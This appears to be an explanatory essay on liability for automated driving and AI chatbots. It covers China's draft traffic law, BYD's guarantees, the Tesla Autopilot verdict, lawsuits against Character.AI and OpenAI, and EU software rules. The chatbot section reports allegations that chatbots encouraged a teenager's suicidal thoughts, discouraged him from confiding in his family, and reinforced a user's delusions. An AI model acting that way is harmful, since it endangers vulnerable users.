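China's legislature began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on August 25, 2026. Under the draft, if a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving is active, its manufacturer or importer would be held responsible, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The company could avoid responsibility by proving that the automated system was unrelated to the violation. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the public could comment until September 26. The revision was still a draft in late November.

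Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules. The proposal also deals mainly with offences, so it would not by itself make the carmaker pay for every injury. *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, an unofficial guide to the draft, lists further provisions: carmakers would have to prevent drivers from activating the system outside its intended conditions, and police could retrieve a car's data after a crash.

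This would make Level 3 riskier for carmakers than Level 2, even if the software were nearly the same. Suppose a carmaker already sells a good Level 2 system, and selling it as Level 3 would gain the company 15 but cause an expected harm of 50. If the carmaker bears a tenth of the harm, it would pay 5, so it releases the system as Level 3. If it bears half, it would pay 25, so it keeps selling the system as Level 2. Liability could therefore delay Level 3 without reducing how much cars on the road steer themselves. Nobody can yet tell whether this is happening in China, because carmakers there also need permits for Level 3.

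### BYD offers to pay

In July 2025, BYD voluntarily took on some of this liability by promising to cover losses from automatic parking in cars with God's Eye. Owners could go to BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so a claim would not raise next year's premium.

On May 28, 2026, BYD extended the idea to city navigation for one year. It promised to pay, with no upper limit, for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries when a driver using the system properly causes an accident. BYD's chairman described this as accepting the responsibilities of Levels 3 and 4 while still at Level 2, according to Gasgoo.

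The conditions are narrower than that suggests. The insurance news outlet 慧保天下 (2026), in *比亚迪免费、无上限兜底智驾高阶功能风险*, sets them out:

- The car must have one of the two more expensive versions of God's Eye, which use lidar. The version without lidar, which most of BYD's cheaper cars have, doesn't qualify.
- Highway navigation and adaptive cruise control are excluded, as are taxis and other commercial vehicles.
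- New cars qualify from delivery if the customer buys before May 28, 2027. Existing owners get a year's cover after updating their software.
- The guarantee stays with the car, whoever owns or drives it.

An owner who has an accident needs a police report on who was at fault. BYD's technical department then decides whether the guarantee applies. If it refuses, the owner can claim on ordinary insurance. BYD has not published its criteria, and no outside body checks the decisions.

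This guarantee would not cover a crash like the one near Tongling, which happened on a highway. The same crash in a city would be a hard case because the driver took control at least a second before the impact. BYD would have to decide whether the accident happened while she was using the system, and that decision would determine whether it paid millions of yuan.

At least 12 other carmakers had already offered protection plans, by the count of 慧保天下.

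| | BYD's city guarantee | Rivals' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | Often free for the first year, then a subscription; sometimes part of the price of the option |
| Maximum payment | None | Up to 6 million yuan |
| Who stands behind it | BYD | Usually the carmaker, in a few cases with an insurer |
| Duration | One year | Can continue if the owner subscribes |

A free guarantee is better for the owner, at least while it lasts. It also puts more pressure on the carmaker, because a company that charges for protection can cover the cost of accidents by raising the fee. But even a promise to pay without limit is worth little if the carmaker runs out of money, while an insurer-backed plan can survive the carmaker's failure. Jiyue, a brand whose parent company, Jidu, entered court-supervised restructuring in May 2026, offered an insurer-backed plan.

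### Did the parking guarantee raise use from 21% to 93%?

BYD says the use of automatic parking rose from 21% to 93% after it introduced the first guarantee. If that is right, accepting liability greatly increased the use of a feature that many owners had ignored. But BYD presented these figures while launching the second guarantee, and 财经网's *比亚迪率先承诺为城市领航安全兜底* (2026), which reads like a company announcement, does not explain how BYD measured use.

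The meaning of the 93% figure depends heavily on what was measured. If 93% of all parking manoeuvres were automatic, owners would almost have stopped parking by hand. More plausibly, 93% of owners had tried the feature at least once. Within a fixed group of owners, that share can only rise, with or without a guarantee. If 21% had tried the feature by July 2025, and each month 22% of those who had not yet tried it did so, the share would reach 93% ten months later.

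BYD also gave no comparison group. Over the same period, the company may have improved the software, and owners may have heard from friends that it worked. A useful test would compare parking use in the weeks just before and after the announcement, with the software unchanged. BYD could also compare Chinese owners with owners of similar cars abroad, where the guarantee did not apply.

Some increase is still plausible. A driver who worries about scratching a car has a good reason to try automatic parking if BYD will pay for the damage. That reason is much weaker in city traffic, where the driver is also afraid of hurting someone, because BYD can pay for an injury but can't undo it or take the driver's penalty points.

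### A signal of quality, or a way to sell cars?

A guarantee can be evidence of quality because it costs more to offer on a bad product. Suppose an owner drives 3,000 km a year with city navigation, and the system causes four accidents per million kilometres, each costing 10,000 yuan. The guarantee then costs the carmaker 120 yuan a year per car, or 1,200 if the system is ten times as dangerous. If offering the guarantee brings in an extra 500 yuan of profit per car, only the carmaker with the safer system gains from it, so a buyer could reasonably trust a company that offers it.

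This works only if the company pays the claims. If the careless carmaker rejects three-quarters of them, its cost falls to 300 yuan and it profits from the guarantee too. BYD's control over which claims to pay is therefore a serious weakness, even if it treats every customer fairly. The promise would be much more informative if BYD published how many claims it received, how many it refused and why.

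BYD also had commercial reasons for offering the guarantee. When it announced the guarantee, it began offering the lidar version across its range as a 12,000-yuan option. At 120 yuan a year, the guarantee would cost 1% of that price. Invezz's *BYD expands ‘God’s Eye’ rollout amid EV price war* reports that the launch came amid slowing sales at home and BYD's steepest quarterly fall in profit since 2020. Invezz is an investor site and not the strongest source, but BYD also said in its own announcement that encouraging use was an aim.

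The two readings are compatible, since a believable promise helps sell cars. The parking guarantee looks like a fairly good signal, because parking accidents are cheap, frequent enough to count and easy for owners to notice. The city guarantee is a weaker signal, because it lasts only a year and serious crashes are so rare that many owners will never learn how BYD handles one. It still suggests that BYD expects few expensive accidents on city streets.

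Neither guarantee delayed the product. BYD announced city navigation for its more expensive cars in February 2025, 15 months before it offered to pay for accidents. If the second guarantee increases use, it could also increase the total number of accidents, even though BYD pays for more of them.

An independent insurer might put more lasting pressure on carmakers. In March 2026 Beijing's financial regulator announced work on insurance for cars from Level 2 to Level 4, under which the insurer would pay first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A large insurer would see thousands of crashes and could afford engineers to read the logs, while an injured pedestrian may face a carmaker only once. If such insurers regularly recovered money from carmakers, s would rise without further changes to the law.

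### The verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

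Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted he was not watching the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers use it elsewhere, monitored them poorly and exaggerated what it could do. American safety investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for.

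On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The case also shows why access to data matters. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, The Washington Post reported. Few victims can afford to hire such an expert.

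Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, which suggests it expected to do better in court. It had some reason to, because it had won two California jury trials over Autopilot in 2023.

With punitive damages, the verdict would make Tesla pay almost 1.9 times the harm that the jury measured, far above the tipping point of 0.3 in the worked example. But most crashes never reach a jury. If one in ten similar crashes ended in such a verdict and Tesla paid nothing for the others, s would be only 0.19. About one in six would have to end that way for s to pass the tipping point. Delay also reduces the value of the payment. The jury decided more than six years after the crash, and at 10% interest, a payment of 100 in six years is worth only 56 today.

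In September 2025 Tesla settled, on confidential terms, a case over a 2019 crash in California in which a 15-year-old boy died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup truck. Settling became more attractive to Tesla once a jury had shown how much it might award, so the verdict may have raised what Tesla pays even in cases that never reach trial.

There is little sign that the verdict made Tesla more cautious about its products. The company released a major new version of Full Self-Driving two months later. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most American states forbid it. Tesla had made its biggest addition to Autopilot's safeguards before the verdict, in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars to strengthen warnings to inattentive drivers. The recall followed an investigation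 by the federal safety regulator, so the lawsuit does not explain it.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American law makes it easier to sue over a defective product than over bad advice. A maker can be liable for a dangerous design even if it was careful. Courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the information in the book was not a product. A chatbot is harder to classify because it provides information, as the encyclopedia did, but is also a designed system, like a machine.

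The first important test was a lawsuit in Florida. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She claimed that the app was defectively designed, failed to warn of its dangers and drew her son into a harmful dependence.

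Character.AI argued that the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat them as protected speech at that stage and let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This was one trial judge's decision on whether a case could continue, so other courts need not follow it.

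The contrast between Google and Character.AI fits the theory that a firm with little to lose takes more risks. Character.AI's founders worked on Google's chatbot technology before leaving in 2021. One of them, Noam Shazeer, has said that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. Google had a reputation and a great deal of money to protect, and the start-up had neither. But Google later paid Character.AI to license its technology and rehired its founders, and the judge let claims against Google go ahead.

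In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas for undisclosed amounts. The settlements meant that no jury or appeals court would decide in these cases whether the app was a defective product.

OpenAI faces similar claims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. This resembles a carmaker's defence at Level 2, where the instructions also leave responsibility with the user, but a teenager in distress is much less suited to supervising a product than a licensed driver is.

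Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests so that it could launch the model before Google. If a court accepted this, early release itself would become part of the case against a company. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. As of early 2026, no jury had ruled on any of the claims against OpenAI.

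In China, by contrast, a Supreme People's Court opinion makes a company whose chatbot damages someone's reputation or privacy liable if it fails to act promptly after a complaint. This rule would suit a case like the false BBC headlines, where someone could identify and report the error. But it gives a company less reason to test before release, because its duty to act begins only when the first victims complain.

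### Safeguards after the lawsuits

Both chatbot companies added protections soon after families sued them.

| Company | Event | Safeguards that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia sues, October 2024 | The same week: links to a suicide helpline, clearer reminders that the characters are not people, a notice after an hour's use |
| Character.AI | Two Texas families sue, December 2024 | Three days later: a separate model for teenagers; tools for parents in March 2025 |
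| Character.AI | More families sue and federal regulators open an inquiry, September 2025 | By November 25, 2025: no open-ended chats for under-18s |
| OpenAI | Raine's parents sue, August 2025 | September 29, 2025: parental controls; January 2026: software that estimates a user's age |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits had an effect, but that effect is hard to separate from the effects of other pressures. A company can't build a separate model in three days, so Character.AI must have begun that work before the Texas families sued. Parents also testified to the US Senate in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. The lawsuits probably brought some announcements forward and made it harder to abandon the work.

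Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers is the strongest response, because the company gave up part of its product. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, though some teenagers may have lied about their age. The ban came about three years after the app opened to the public, and the company could have withheld the feature from children at the start.

OpenAI also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing low use, with only about 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. By then several lawsuits had named the model, so keeping it available had also become riskier.

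Some safeguards made wider use easier. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, but that it now had better tools and could relax most of the restrictions for adults. Age checks protect teenagers and also let a company offer adults material it had withheld from everyone.

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so there is no evidence of its effects yet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business, so people harmed by a project like OpenClaw could have nobody to sue under these rules.

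The directive should make several of the claims described above easier to win in Europe. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A company can't avoid liability through its terms of use, and a warning alone doesn't make a dangerous product safe.

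Companies also remain responsible after the sale for software they still control. If an over-the-air update makes a car dangerous, or the carmaker fails to supply a necessary safety update, the carmaker can't avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. This removes much of the legal advantage of selling now and finishing the software later.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so it usually wouldn't apply if a phone assistant booked the wrong flight or exposed a bank balance. Companies may also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries can limit this defence. It should not help a company that merely skipped a test, because it depends on what science could have revealed.

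### When liability produces a safeguard instead of a delay

Liability may have changed chatbots without delaying them because reducing the harm often costs a company less than giving up the sales. In the worked example, a firm gains 60 from releasing a feature that causes 200 of harm. If s rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the firm would pay 80 and would do better to wait. But if a safeguard costing 5 can cut the harm in half, the firm pays 40 for the harm and 5 for the safeguard, so it still gains 15 by releasing the safer product on the original date.

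Adding the safeguard before release would be a good result, but companies often added it after the harm, probably because they had expected to pay very little. The early chatbot cases and the Tesla verdict could change that expectation for later products, but it is too soon to see any effect on release dates. Some delays may also never become public, since a company has no reason to announce that its lawyers stopped a launch.

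Liability is most likely to stop a product when a firm earns little from it and could owe a lot. Medical implants provide the best evidence. After implants failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients sued raw material suppliers as well as the manufacturers. DuPont had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each jaw implant. It won most of its cases but spent millions on lawyers. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that inventors then patented fewer new implants.

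A small supplier of one part of a driver-assistance system could be in a similar position. The new European rules let victims sue the makers of defective components, including software. BYD can treat accidents as a cost of selling cars, but a supplier that earns a few hundred yuan per car may decide that one fatal crash would cost more than the contract is worth.
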